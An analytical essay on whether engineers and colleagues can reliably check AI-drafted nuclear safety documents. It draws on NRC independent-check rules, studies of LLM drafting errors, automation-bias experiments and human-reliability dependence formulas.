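The alternative is to treat the engineer as the author, because the engineer chose the sources, wrote the prompt and decided what to keep. The engineer used the model much as an earlier engineer used a calculator. In that case, the colleague still needs to check the work.

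The second interpretation is stronger. A parallel NRC rule for the storage of spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, requires checkers other than those "responsible for" the original design. Nobody can hold a model responsible, so the responsibility falls on the engineer, who therefore cannot be the checker. Ji's defence of AI drafting supports the same conclusion, because it relies on a named person to make every assertion. If a company names the engineer as that person, it cannot also count the engineer as the independent check.

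There is still a case for making the engineer the checker. People overlook their own mistakes, so an engineer who did not write the text may be better at finding its errors. If the engineer calculated the setpoint from the transmitter data before opening the draft, the check would be independent of the model's errors. But someone else would then have to do the author's job of working out what the trip should do and answering for it, so either arrangement takes two people.

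Documents that come only under the sixth criterion, which covers issuing instructions, procedures and drawings, get less protection. Authorised staff must review each document for adequacy and approve it, but the reviewer does not have to be someone other than the author. In a test procedure for the pressure trip, the pass mark is an acceptance criterion and comes under the rule on design control, but the step for reopening the valve to the transmitter arguably comes only under the rule on issuing documents. Unless the company's own procedures require more, the engineer who prompted the model might be the only person who reviews that step.

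Appendix B may also come to apply to fewer companies. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an Appendix T, which eligible applicants could use instead. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), Appendix T would set performance-based criteria and allow a graded approach to quality requirements. The proposal appears not to have been final in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change finalised under the executive order that led to both.

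### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on certain drawings and reports. According to *Misrepresentation*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the seal means that either the engineer drafted the document or others prepared it under the engineer's "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision.

It is not obvious how an engineer supervises a language model. North Carolina's rule, as described in ethics slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), requires the engineer to direct the work and have authority to change or reject it throughout its development. The engineer must also know the work's limitations and special requirements, keep the associated records and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The engineer bears the burden of demonstrating all this.

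An engineer who tells a model which events to analyse, rejects its first calculation and works out the setpoint with it could probably meet that standard, but one who only corrects the grammar of a finished requirement probably could not. If the engineer could explain the 2385 psig trip setpoint only by saying that it came from the model, they would not have been in responsible charge, even if the number was right.

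NSPE has also considered a case in which an engineer entered a client's information into AI software and got a draft report after a few refining prompts. The engineer was unfamiliar with the software and so gave the draft what the case describes as a thorough review. The engineer cross-checked key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrases, adjusted some wording to personalise the draft, and applied a seal to it for the client.

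Only cross-checking the key facts verified any engineering, and it would not have revealed a fact missing from the report. The online search guarded against plagiarism, and the personalised wording made the report sound more like the engineer without making it more accurate. Under North Carolina's rule, much would depend on whether the engineer had directed the analysis and could defend its conclusions.

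An engineer in responsible charge must therefore do more than approve the work. But that role puts the engineer in the position of an author, so a reactor design would still need an independent check.

### What a clinician must be able to review

US law excludes software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation if the software meets four criteria. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains the fourth. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

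To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also considers the software's level of automation, according to National Law Review.

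One of the FDA's examples is close to a drafting AI. The software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The summary is for the patient's report and includes a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. If the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. But if the recommendation draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, the software remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

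For the pressure trip, this condition would require a drafting AI to show which calculation it used, mention any conflicting one and list the data it lacked. That would make verification much easier for the engineer but would not ensure that the engineer does it, because the FDA's criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. Responsible charge binds the engineer but places no demands on the software, so a company could sensibly adopt both.

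"Independently" also means different things in the two industries. For the FDA, clinicians are independent if they use their own judgement instead of relying mainly on the software. Under Appendix B, the checker has to be a different person from the designer. A clinician can often examine the patient or order another test to get evidence that the software did not supply. An engineer reviewing a hazard list for an unbuilt reactor has mostly documents to work from, and the model may have selected which of them to cite.

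### The same review as before

A defender of exclusion by consequence can reply that this asks too much, because review has never been perfect and human drafts go through the same process. Lara and colleagues recall that in the early to mid-1990s, NRC inspectors found discrepancies between some plants' safety analysis reports and the plants as built or modified. Some of the underlying deficiencies affected whether required equipment could do its job. People had written and approved those documents without a language model. If society accepts that standard of review for human drafts, it seems arbitrary to insist on a higher one for AI drafts.

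The reply is correct that a check need not be perfect. None of the tool standards requires certainty, and Appendix B accepts a design review by a colleague in the same office. An AI draft that cites a source for every number can even be easier to verify than a human draft whose author left the reasons in a notebook.

But the reply assumes that the review is the same. When an engineer writes a hazard analysis and a colleague checks it, two people think about the plant, and the first has to think hard enough to produce the list of hazards. If a model writes the list, the engineer reads it and no colleague checks it, the form may still have a signature in every box, but only one person has thought about the plant, and perhaps only about the events the model mentioned.

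The colleague also loses a source of information. Ji observes that engineering records leave gaps because a reviewer can usually ask the author what a figure means. A model can also generate an explanation, but it may compose that explanation only when asked, and the engineer who prompted it may not know what the figure means.

A company can restore most of what is missing by having the engineer do the analysis before the model drafts anything and by keeping the colleague's check. The documented process would then match the old one, but people may read a fluent AI draft less critically than a colleague's and so catch fewer errors.

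## How often people catch errors in AI drafts

The fourth premise of the argument for exclusion by consequence is that review catches serious errors in an AI's drafts at least as well as in drafts written without AI. Researchers have studied how many errors AI drafts contain and how many of those errors reviewers catch, but mostly in different industries. Nuclear laboratories have had language models draft safety documents and then listed the errors. Medical researchers have given doctors faulty AI output and counted how many noticed the faults.

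### What goes wrong in the drafts

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool drafted the first chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter covered a small, hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test building. Safety analysts who read the draft found references to boron control and emergency core cooling systems, which this reactor does not have. The draft also put the reactor's power at 600 megawatts, although the building can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. One analyst guessed that the model was generalising from larger reactors of the same type.

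The obvious faults were repetition, first-person comments on the progress of the writing and scraps of conversation between AI agents. Missing content, such as design figures and clear safety classifications, was harder to notice. Some of those figures did not exist yet, and others were in tables that the search software could not read.

The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would halve the time needed to write the analysis. Nobody timed the work, and there was no approved document in the same format for comparison. The estimate also does not separate writing from verification, so it does not test Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction that a sufficiently careful review would take longer than writing the document without AI.

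The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because the laboratory's government cloud did not yet offer anything newer. The researchers also gave the prompt for one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In that section, GPT-4o gave the limit on leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, while both newer models gave the design document's figure of 5,500. A building tested against GPT-4o's figure could leak almost twice as much as the design permits and still pass.

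However, GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down. Sonnet 4.6 described that system in detail, and the evaluators gave it full marks. It wrote that the system trips on a vote of two out of four, but then mentioned only three channels, A, B and C. The source documents may explain the difference, and the evaluators do not comment on it, but an engineer verifying a trip requirement would have to ask where the fourth channel was.

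Changing the search settings also changed the errors. When the researchers let the tool use loosely relevant passages, the draft gained features common in nuclear plants but not clearly supported by the sources, such as a secondary control centre. With the strictest setting, the draft lost the wind and snow loads. These were single runs, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, a company that tunes its tool to prevent invented text may get more omissions.

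In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a larger demonstration on the same hypothetical reactor. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, turned the reactor's preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of a licence application in one day. The department says this usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, consistency and missing information. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Neither account includes the name of the language model or the number of errors the expert found.

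A department spokesperson said the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. If a draft gave the pressure trip's setpoint of 2385 psig as the top of the normal range, a reviewer who searched the plant's records for that number would find it attached to the right system, and would see the mistake only by also checking what the number meant.

Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, sorted errors by cause. A power uprate is permission to run a reactor at higher power, and the application draws on thousands of pages of plant records. The researchers let a model search 6,662 pages about the Farley nuclear plant and asked it questions that a person drafting the application might ask. They describe five types of failure:

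| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong document | The model gives the containment's design pressure as 55 psig, from a generic template, when the plant's own figure is 54 |
| The model misinterprets the source | It gives the correct 54 psig but cites a table that does not contain the figure |
| The model relies on its training instead of the records | It explains what the containment spray does, although the search returned nothing relevant |
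| The model invents a fact | It expands MSLB, which means "main steam line break", as "minor stationary leak" |
| The model declines to answer | It replies that it does not know what MSLB means, although the records contain the answer |

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often each type occurs. The model was Phi-3-small, a 2024 Microsoft model that the laboratory could run on its own computers.

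In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) then had models draft parts of the application. Writing about the machinery that moves the control rods, an assistant based on GPT-4o said that updated loads were within allowable limits, although nobody had calculated them. It also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. When the researchers let it search the plant's records, it got the temperature wrong again and cited the wrong edition of an engineering code. The false sentence about loads would be hard for a reviewer to catch because other plants' applications contain almost the same sentence. The reviewer would have to ask for the calculation to find out that it was false.

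In February 2025 the same team asked several of OpenAI's leading models for the containment design pressure at six plants. The worst model got two right and the best got all six. But when the researchers added the words "in psig" to a question about one plant, the best model gave the wrong pressure for that plant.

More recently, Mandelli and colleagues counted the errors in 47 sections that their system drafted for the university reactor. They found four critical factual errors and six unsupported claims about systems the reactor does not have, or about one problem for every five sections. After improving the instructions and redrafting nine sections, they counted no unsupported claims. They do not name the model.

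Several of these models are now old. GPT-4o had been out for nearly two years when the Idaho team published its results, and the newer models' better scores suggest that current ones make fewer errors of this kind. All the counts also include only the errors that readers noticed. To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, someone has to know in advance where they are.

### Eighteen drafts, four of them wrong

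Biro and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with draft replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

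On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, only five noticed the child's emergency, and one caught all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. In a company's records, the tracked changes would make these reviews look thorough.

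Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement. It can cause errors of commission, where people accept something wrong because it is in the output, as with the vaccination advice. It can also cause errors of omission, where people miss something because the output leaves it out, as with the child's emergency. A hazard list that leaves out the feedwater pumps could lead an engineer to make the same kind of error.

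In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, since people grow more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If that is right, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, even while the total number of errors falls.

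The experiment was small, with one simulated task and only four errors. It also had no group of doctors who checked drafts by colleagues or wrote their own replies, so it cannot show that AI made detection worse. A tired doctor writing from scratch might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. This comparison matters because it determines how good the AI has to be. AI drafting leaves fewer errors than human drafting only if

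errors in AI drafts / errors in human drafts < (1 − share caught in human drafts) / (1 − share caught in AI drafts)

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught about a third of the errors in AI drafts. Suppose the same doctors would have caught 90% of serious errors in a colleague's drafts. For fewer serious errors to get past review, the AI would have to make less than 15% as many as the colleague (0.1/0.667). If the doctors would have caught only half of the colleague's errors, the AI would have to make less than 75% as many. Nobody measured how many errors the doctors catch in colleagues' drafts, so the experiment shows that review of AI drafts can be poor, but not whether it is worse than review of colleagues' drafts.

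*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of software logs from 75 health professionals in New York, puts their use of AI drafts at only 19.4%. This supports the third premise, that a reviewer can reject a draft, in everyday use. It is little evidence about the fourth, because the software drafted replies even to messages that nobody answered, and a professional may discard a draft because of its tone or length.

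Missing context is one common reason for editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations that compared real replies with drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often lacked clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). A doctor who knows the patient may notice what is missing, as may an engineer who knows the plant, but a contractor who doesn't know the plant would be less likely to notice.

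### Good advice and bad advice

Other experiments have tested AI that gives a diagnosis or rating instead of drafting text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

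When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. A company would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, so the experiment does not predict error rates in practice. But it shows that specialists will accept a wrong rating even with the evidence in front of them.

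Stein summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with and without help from an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when such an AI does more good than harm. If a share p of its advice is bad and accurate advice adds g points, it helps on average when

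p × 11.3 < (1 − p) × g

With g between 2.9 and 4.4, the limit for p is between 20% and 28%. This assumes that the two effects combine in proportion, which the study did not test. Still, the result suggests that an AI that is right nine times out of ten could improve average accuracy, even though some clinicians would make mistakes by following it.

Language models have also helped doctors directly. In a trial by Goh and colleagues on patients with chest pain, which Stein also summarises, advice from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might help more.

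But the fourth premise is about serious errors, which an average can hide. If an AI slightly improves 99 routine requirements and leads the reviewer to accept a wrong word in the hundredth, average quality rises but the plant loses its safety trip. Errors like this have already harmed patients. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

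### The comparison with human drafts

Radiology departments divide drafting and review much as engineering offices do. A junior doctor often drafts the report on a scan, and a certified radiologist reviews it. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a large study in which readers judged chest X-ray reports written by radiologists or by AI without human help. The readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. In the readers' judgment, the AI missed a finding in 18.5% of its reports and the radiologists in 17.8% of theirs.

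In another study in the same review, readers compared AI reports with clinicians' reports on two sets of X-rays. At least half of the readers rated the AI report at least as good as the clinician's in 77.7% of cases in one set and 56.1% in the other. Both kinds of report contained clinically significant errors. For this task, AI drafts come close to human ones, which supports the assumption that an AI need not make more serious errors than the people it replaces. But the readers judged quality, so neither result measures how many errors a radiologist would catch before signing an AI's draft.

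Reports drafted by people also leave the radiology department with errors. *RadCLARE*, a 2025 paper on software for finding errors in radiology reports, puts the error rate in US reports as high as 10–15%, even though certified radiologists review them. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a 2026 paper on similar software, cites evidence that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors that matter to the patient.

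The radiologists and Biro's family doctors had different tasks and different errors to find, and checking reports is part of a radiologist's daily work. The difference between that 10% and the two thirds that Biro's doctors missed therefore isn't good evidence that AI makes reviewers far worse. The 10% is also a background figure from the introduction to a paper on something else.

A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same requirements with the same planted errors. One group would be told that a colleague wrote the requirements and the other that an AI did. A third group could write the requirements from the source documents, which would show what errors people make without a draft. To distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence, each of the first two groups would need about 200 chances to catch an error, for example 20 engineers with ten errors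 each.

### Reviews that take months

A doctor may answer a patient's message in a minute, but reviewing a nuclear safety document can take months. Stein argues that this kind of review weakens some causes of automation bias, because reviewers have time to think and must give their reasons in writing, and several people see the same document. An engineer can also repeat a calculation or look up a source, which few doctors would do for a routine message.

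The evidence that time protects reviewers is weak. Stein cites experiments in which time pressure changed how people made risky choices, but they did not involve checking documents. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians deferred to wrong advice even without the usual time pressure of a clinic. Stein concludes that time alone is not enough, because protection depends on reviewers continuing to reason independently.

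Several reviewers may also help less than expected. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities an automated system had not flagged. In a company, each reviewer may assume that someone else has compared the draft with its sources.

Slow work also has its own problems. Reviewers who see good drafts month after month may get used to accepting them. Long documents make it tempting to let the AI judge whether anything is missing. Staff who no longer do analysis themselves may lose the skill they need to recognise a bad analysis. These changes happen gradually, so a test in the first month of using a tool would probably not reveal them.

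A better model makes this problem worse in one respect. Suppose an engineer reviews two AI drafts a week. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, the engineer sees one about every ten weeks. If one in 500 does, the average wait is almost five years, and the engineer has to stay attentive through hundreds of good drafts in between. Far fewer errors would get through, even if the engineer became much less careful, but the company could no longer tell from ordinary work whether the engineer would catch the next one.

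Organisations can also encourage too much trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews fired on one British and one US aircraft that their system had classified as threats, and three people died. According to an analysis that Stein cites, the crews' training was at fault because it put too little emphasis on independently verifying the system's classifications. The crews had very little time, unlike engineers reviewing documents, but a company can make the same mistake when it trains its reviewers.

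Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, because large-scale use of AI there is only beginning. The paper is also mainly about reviewers who use AI to summarise and check safety evidence, not engineers who check AI drafts. Both groups see a machine's version before forming their own, so the same bias is plausible in engineers. It is not known how strong the bias is when they have weeks to spend and sources to consult.

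### What might raise detection

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians do better with a biased AI when it explains itself. Their accuracy was 9.1 percentage points lower than without AI when the biased AI gave explanations and 11.3 points lower when it gave none, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A language model can also write a persuasive explanation for a wrong setpoint, so asking for its reasons doesn't replace checking the calculation.

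Personal accountability has better support. Stein cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who felt personally responsible for their judgements made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. This suggests that an engineer who expects to defend the 2385 psig setpoint to colleagues will check it more carefully than one who only has to complete a review form.

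Training can also help. According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures during training reduces their automation bias more than warning them that failures are possible. Even this training does not remove the bias.

A company could apply the same idea to documents by planting errors in some of its drafts. Stein proposes periodic blind tests of this kind, and Drapeau proposes a similar test. Stein also proposes recording how often reviewers accept or change what the AI wrote. The medical experiments show that planted errors can be used to measure how often people catch mistakes. Stein cites no trial that checked whether the tests also make document reviewers more careful, but the results from pilot training make it plausible.

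The tests need enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a hazard deleted from a list. The company also needs a reliable record of every planted error, so that none ends up in the approved document.

Stein's advice that reviewers form a view before seeing the draft has less support. Stein cites no trial of it, and Siddique's figures in favour of it are assumptions. There is some evidence that forming a view first would not be enough. In several older studies, clinicians who had already given a diagnosis changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting an automated system. In a flight simulator, pilots followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments.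 A reviewer could guard against this by writing down their first view and giving a reason for any later change.

Links from each claim to its source make verification faster, but they help only if reviewers open them. One of the two containment pressures in the power-uprate study comes from a generic template, which prints it as [55]. The square brackets probably mean that each plant should put in its own number, so a reviewer who followed the link would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. The other pressure, 54 psig, came with an exact reference to a table that did not contain the number, which a reviewer who trusted the reference without opening it would have missed.

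Besides providing source links, Mandelli and colleagues' system marks places where evidence is missing. The first draft had 201 of these markers, in 28 of its 47 sections. Separate software compared numbers across chapters and found three conflicts, including two different figures for the reactor's rated power. These features found real problems, but the researchers did not measure whether they helped people catch more of the remaining errors. Reviewers might even catch fewer errors in the other 19 sections if they assumed that no marker meant nothing was missing.

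The Department of Energy plans to add a scoring rubric for Gordian's output and an AI agent that checks drafts against NRC guidance. The agent could apply the same checklist to all 208 pages without getting tired. But it would not be an independent check if it relied on the same model or sources as the drafting tool.

Stein also recommends that staff regularly do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills, but again cites no trial. If a company planted the same kinds of errors in reviews with and without AI, it could also compare how many its own engineers catch in each. The fourth premise depends on this comparison, which the medical experiments do not provide.

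## How many errors survive several checks

Before anyone relies on a safety document, an engineer usually reviews the draft, a colleague checks it, and a regulator may examine it again. How well these checks protect the plant depends on how many errors each person misses and whether they miss the same ones.

### One draft and two checkers

Suppose an AI drafts a safety analysis with 400 statements that matter to safety, such as setpoints, voting rules and operating limits. If 1% of them are wrong, the draft contains four errors. An engineer then reviews it and misses some share of the errors, called the miss rate:

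errors that remain = statements × error rate × miss rate

If the engineer misses 10% of errors, an average of 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4 errors remain per document. If the engineer misses 35%, the average is 1.4. These inputs are illustrative. If errors occur independently, about one document in three still has at least one error at the 10% miss rate, and about three in four do at 35%.

A colleague then checks the same document. Working alone, the colleague would also miss 10% of the errors. If the two people's misses are independent, the colleague misses a tenth of the remaining 0.4 errors, which leaves 0.04 per document, or one error in every 25 documents. But the only errors left for the colleague to find are those the engineer missed, and whatever misled the engineer may mislead the colleague too.

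The nuclear industry has a standard way to allow for this. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278) helps analysts estimate how often plant workers make mistakes. It defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas. In the table, N is the colleague's miss rate when working alone. Each formula gives the colleague's miss rate for errors that the engineer has already missed.

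| Dependence | Formula | Miss rate if N = 10% | Errors left from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.04 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 0.09 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 0.22 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.4 |

Under high dependence, the colleague misses 55% of the remaining errors instead of 10%. A more careful colleague would hardly help, because even someone who misses 1% when working alone would miss 50.5% of these errors. If each additional colleague is highly dependent on the one before, it takes four to catch as many errors as one independent checker (0.55⁴ is about 9%). A company that wants better checking should therefore make one check more independent before it adds more checkers.

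### What makes a checker independent

In its 1980 draft of the handbook, the NRC calls complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Dependence increases when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities, or when two tasks are close together in time. Two engineers from the same office who read the same draft on the same afternoon meet all these conditions.

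The draft handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with a person who fills in a tax return and then checks it. Someone who adds up a column of figures again in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Dependence is low if they add from the bottom up, and practically zero if they start afresh a day later. Waiting does not help if they misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, because they will probably read it the same way again. In another version, the taxpayer gives an accounting firm a believable but false record of expenses. The firm does its arithmetic independently but has no way to discover that the record is false.

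An engineer who checks an AI's draft only against passages the AI selected can approve a superseded setpoint, because those passages may come from an outdated calculation. Even a less skilled colleague could catch that error by getting the current calculation from the plant's records.

The handbook also gives a failure rate for checkers, which the NRC uses in a companion procedure from 1983. It puts the chance that a person looking at a switch in the wrong position fails to notice at 5%, with a range from 1% to 25%. The rate is that high because the checker expects the switch to be right and so tends to see it that way. A paragraph can be wrong in many more ways than a switch, so 5% is probably optimistic for a safety analysis. The family doctors who checked AI-drafted replies missed about two thirds of the errors, far above the range.

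The companion procedure also shows how a check can fail before anyone looks at the equipment. In its example, an operator has a 0.9% chance of leaving an emergency diesel generator in the wrong state after a test. A supervisor should then send someone to check it, but may forget to (1%). The person sent may forget to go (0.1%), or may look at the switch and miss the problem (5%). The check therefore fails about 6% of the time, leaving about a 0.05% chance that the generator is unavailable. The NRC warns that a checker does not ordinarily improve reliability this much, but in this example the supervisor orders the check as a separate task.

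In another example from the same procedure, a supervisor signs a test form after confirming that the operator has signed it. The analysis gives no credit for this check because the supervisor has verified only the signature. In the calculation for the AI draft, a manager who approves the document after checking only that it has been signed likewise has a miss rate of 100%.

### How good the dependence figures are

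The formulas look more precise than they are. Yang and Park point out that the handbook's values have no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. All five formulas are versions of one:

miss rate after an earlier miss = a + (1 − a) × N

where a is the degree of dependence. It is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high.

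Yang and Park estimated *a* from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions. Yang and Park list no pairs without a double failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. The same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about two engineers who check a document.

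Evidence from workplaces is no more reassuring. According to Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors than single checking. Many double checks, though, are "primed", meaning that the first person tells the second something that can bias the answer. Watson and Sides similarly write in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of supporting evidence. Double checks may still work, but a company should not assume that the second check catches nine tenths of the errors the first one missed.

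An AI draft also primes the people who check it. Even if the engineer and the colleague never speak, both start from the same fluent text unless one of them works out the most important values before reading it.

### When AI drafting breaks even

Four errors in a draft may be too many or a great improvement, depending on how many a person would have made. AI drafting is no worse if its error rate times its reviewers' miss rate is at most the same product for human drafts. Solved for the miss rate, the condition is

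miss rate for AI drafts ≤ (human error rate × miss rate for human drafts) / AI error rate

Suppose people drafting a document of 400 statements get 3% of them wrong, and reviewers miss 5% of those errors. The draft has 12 errors, and on average 0.6 remain after review. If an AI gets 1% wrong, its draft has 4 errors, and the same number remain after review if reviewers miss 15% of them (0.03 × 0.05/0.01). If reviewers miss 10%, 0.4 errors remain. If they miss 35%, 1.4 remain, more than twice as many as when people write the draft.

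The same condition also provides a strong argument for AI drafting. If the AI's error rate were 0.15%, its drafts would contain no more errors than reviewed human drafts, even if reviewers caught none of the AI's errors. A defender of exclusion by consequence could fairly say that better models will make concerns about weak review less important. How soon that happens depends on how well reviewers check human drafts now. If they miss only 1% of the errors, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.03%.

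Each miss rate must cover all the checks a document receives. If a company lets the engineer who prompts the AI replace the colleague who used to check the engineer's work, it must use the miss rate of one reviewer for the AI draft, not the low miss rate of the old process.

### Longer documents

The condition above assumes that both drafts have the same number of statements. AI makes text easy to produce, so its drafts may be longer. If the AI uses 800 statements where a person used 400, an error rate of 1% produces eight errors instead of four, and the break-even miss rate falls from 15% to 7.5%.

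Length also makes review harder. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control safety case, which may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. It notes that large cases can drive reviewers to superficial rounds that deal mainly with presentation. If the engineer has the same number of hours to check twice as many statements, the miss rate is likely to rise when it needs to fall.

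But a longer document isn't always worse. If the additional 400 statements cover hazards that a human author would have left out, the plant may be safer even though the document contains a few more errors. Statements that describe the same pressure trip in three different chapters only add places for a wrong number. A company should therefore compare drafts that cover the same hazards, and count an omitted hazard as an error.

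### Errors that are harder to spot

A reviewer can be equally careful with both kinds of draft and still miss a larger share of the AI's errors. Suppose ten of the 12 errors in the human draft are obvious, such as a missing unit, and reviewers miss only 2% of them. The other two are subtle, such as a correct number from the wrong calculation, and reviewers miss 20% of those. The errors that remain are

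10 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6

which is the same 5% average as before. The AI makes only four errors, but all of them are subtle, so 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 remain. The AI draft started with a third as many errors and ended with more, although the reviewer's skill and attention did not change. If one of the AI's four errors were obvious, 0.62 would remain and the two processes would be about equal.

The handbook's 1980 draft has a similar contrast. The NRC estimates that a technician who has set up test equipment wrongly will fail to notice the mistake 10% of the time if the resulting error is small, but only 0.1% if it is large. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements, but it is plausible that people miss small errors more often. A language model that rarely makes crude mistakes would mostly make the kind that people overlook.

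Differences in difficulty also make checkers look dependent when they have had no contact at all. If an equally skilled colleague independently checks the human draft, the errors left are

10 × 0.02² + 2 × 0.2² = 0.084

The true number of remaining errors is almost three times the 0.03 (0.6 × 0.05) you would predict from the average miss rate of 5% alone, because the errors that get through the first check are the subtle ones. For the AI draft, which had four subtle errors, 0.16 remain.

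### A model that checks a model's draft

Companies may want another language model as a checker, because it can read all 400 statements in minutes and doesn't get tired. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases, a class that includes safety cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and based the models' instructions on them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and gave comments too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and these scores don't show what share of the errors the models missed.

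A checking model can help if the engineer remains as careful as before. Suppose the model finds 60% of the four errors, and the engineer then reviews the corrected draft. If the engineer still misses 10%, an average of 0.16 errors remain, compared with 0.4 without the model. But if the engineer relaxes because the model has already checked everything, and now misses 35%, 0.56 remain, which is more than without the model. At that miss rate, the model would have to find more than 71% of the errors to reduce the number that remain.

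False alarms can also make the engineer less attentive. If a model flags 90% of the four errors and 5% of the 396 correct statements, the engineer gets about 23 flags, fewer than four of them real. After dismissing a dozen false alarms, the engineer might also dismiss the flag on the wrong setpoint.

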